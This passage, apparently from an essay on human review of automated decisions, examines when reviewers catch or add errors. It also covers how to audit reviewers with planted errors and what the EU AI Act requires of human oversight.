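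Showing people the evidence directly also helps them find errors. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated the accuracy of wrong statements about data. The average rating was 1.63 with no explanation, 0.03 with the program code and −2.17 with citations to the underlying data. People given the code had to trace its logic themselves, and some never found the error. French law students had similar trouble with a reversed comparison in Catala. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built from extracts of the evidence did not increase over-reliance among people checking facts.

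Few studies have tested real reviewers, and none of these experiments gave them a derivation from a symbolic reasoner. The caseworkers and radiologists used language models or simulated AI, and the people who saw argument graphs were solving puzzles. The closest tests with formal rules involved the law students and the four people who tried LEGOS-SLEEC, none of whom reviewed decisions for a living. Medicine has a similar shortage. For *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations and found 51. They rejected 90 other papers after reading them in full because no health professional had taken part in the evaluation.

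### When review makes accuracy worse

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and these mistakes can outnumber the errors they catch. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones but overturns 3% of the correct ones. Ten of the original errors remain and the reviewer adds about 29 (3% of 980), so the total rises from 20 to about 39 and accuracy falls from 98% to about 96%.

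Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, and r the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

d·e > r·(1 − e), which means e > r / (d + r)

With d = 0.5 and r = 0.03, review helps only when more than 5.7% of the outputs are wrong. It is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on a more accurate system.

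One remedy is to send only doubtful cases for review. Suppose the system marks 100 outputs as doubtful, and 14 of the 20 errors are among them:

| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| 100 doubtful cases, 14 of them wrong | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| 100 random cases, 2 of them wrong | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Selection helps because 14% of the doubtful cases are wrong, well above the 5.7% needed. It also cuts the number of reviews by nine-tenths, and a reviewer with more time for each case might catch more than half of the errors. A hybrid system can identify doubtful cases by several signs, such as a detector score near its threshold, a missing fact, or translations that disagree. Reviewers never see the other six errors, which may be the ones where the system's confidence was highest.

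Chohlas-Wood simulated a similar policy for US food assistance. One approach ranks cases by their risk of error, while another uses a language model to flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as using them with flags. The simulation assumes that the model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags are right, which nobody has yet shown in practice. It counts a false flag as five wasted minutes but ignores the risk that a reviewer acts on it and makes a correct payment wrong, so it probably overstates the benefit of review.

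Counting every error equally can also mislead. If the ten errors a nurse catches would have left residents lying on the floor, and the 29 she adds are needless calls for help, her review is well worth having. An organisation should therefore calculate the effect of review separately for each kind of error.

### Testing the audit

Few organisations could give values for d and r for their own staff, but they can measure both by planting errors. They would start with past cases whose right answers independent experts have established, and change one thing in some of them, such as a fact, a rule, an exception or a step of inference. They would vary the type of change, because a reviewer who notices bad arithmetic may overlook a missing exception. They would then mix these cases into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are, and make sure that no planted decision reaches a real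 applicant. Robot operators would need a simulator, since a false alarm on a ward could draw a nurse away from a patient.

The test should measure at least four things:

- The share of planted errors that reviewers catch, by type of error.
- The share of correct outputs that they overturn.
- The time they spend on each case.
- How all of these change with workload, for which the organisation could assign reviewers at random to queues of, say, 20 or 60 cases a day.

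*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Someone can then count how often the AI's result led the clinician to change a right decision to a wrong one, which can't be worked out from the final decision alone.

Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and a reviewer who meets errors that often may become more alert than one who meets them in 2% of cases. But when errors are rare, the test needs many more cases. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be between 27% and 73%. Catching 100 of 200 would narrow the range to between 43% and 57%, but at a 2% error rate the test would need 10,000 cases. A large agency could spread these over several months, while a single care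 home would have to pool its results with others.

Studies of whether people can find errors should count participants who weren't paying attention. In the Los Angeles experiment, 37% of the caseworkers failed a check on whether they had read the instructions carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because competing demands on attention are part of the job.

### Remedies

The best-known remedy is to require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But they don't always work, and three versions failed when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They can also make people reject correct advice more often, which raises r as well as d. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution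 Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. An appeal officer could easily write down a view first, but a caseworker would need more time per case, and an operator with three seconds couldn't do it.

Plain-language rules should be most useful for finding wrong rules and missing exceptions, if the reviewer can compare them with the law. Most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, so the relevant sentence of the law should appear next to the line that relies on it. None of the experiments above tested this with caseworkers.

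A second review can help or hurt, depending on whether one reviewer can change a decision alone. Suppose both reviewers have the rates used above and err independently. If either can overturn an output alone, they leave 5 of the original errors but add 58, for a total of 63. If a second reviewer must confirm every change, she needs to check only the 39 changes the first one proposes. She confirms about 5 of the 10 good changes and 1 of the 29 bad ones, which leaves 16 errors. In practice the gain from requiring confirmation would be smaller, because a case that confuses one reviewer is likely to confuse another, especially if she can see what the first one decided.

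*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override an AI's advice and improved their answers. An agency that rewards caseworkers only for the number of claims they close gives them a reason to accept whatever the system recommends.

### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

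- understand what it can and can't do;
- remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override that output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. Like the Act's testing requirements, these duties don't apply yet.

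*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider can add a warning to the screen, but the agency decides how many cases each person must clear in a day. A warning may not help much anyway. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

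How regulators check compliance will therefore matter a great deal. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a robot has a stop button, but it would take a test with planted errors to show whether the operator presses it in time.

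Critics object that a reviewer without time or authority prevents few errors and mainly gets blamed for them. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on hidden workers, such as junior operators on short contracts, who can then be held liable, and that these systems can act faster than people can intervene. A caseworker who must decide 80 claims in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, little more than it takes to check income. If she approves a wrongful refusal, the agency can point to her signature, although somebody else chose the rules, the software and the workload.

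Oversight can work when organisations give overseers both time and authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says its effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) warns that poor working conditions can erode attention and motivation. Employers can do something about those conditions.

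In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised field trial, with a sample of 4,681, among child-protection workers who decide which reports to investigate. Giving the workers an algorithm's support reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. This shows that workers can do better with a tool than without one, but not how many of the tool's errors they caught. The tool was also not a symbolic reasoner.

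The reply fails wherever an employer gives reviewers neither time nor authority, so an organisation that relies on human review should have to prove that it gives them both. It could publish how many minutes reviewers have per case, guarantee that they can stop or overturn an output without a manager's permission, and report the results of tests in which errors are planted for them to find. If reviewers still miss most of the planted errors, the organisation shouldn't count their review as a safeguard, and responsibility for wrong decisions should stay with the people who chose the system.
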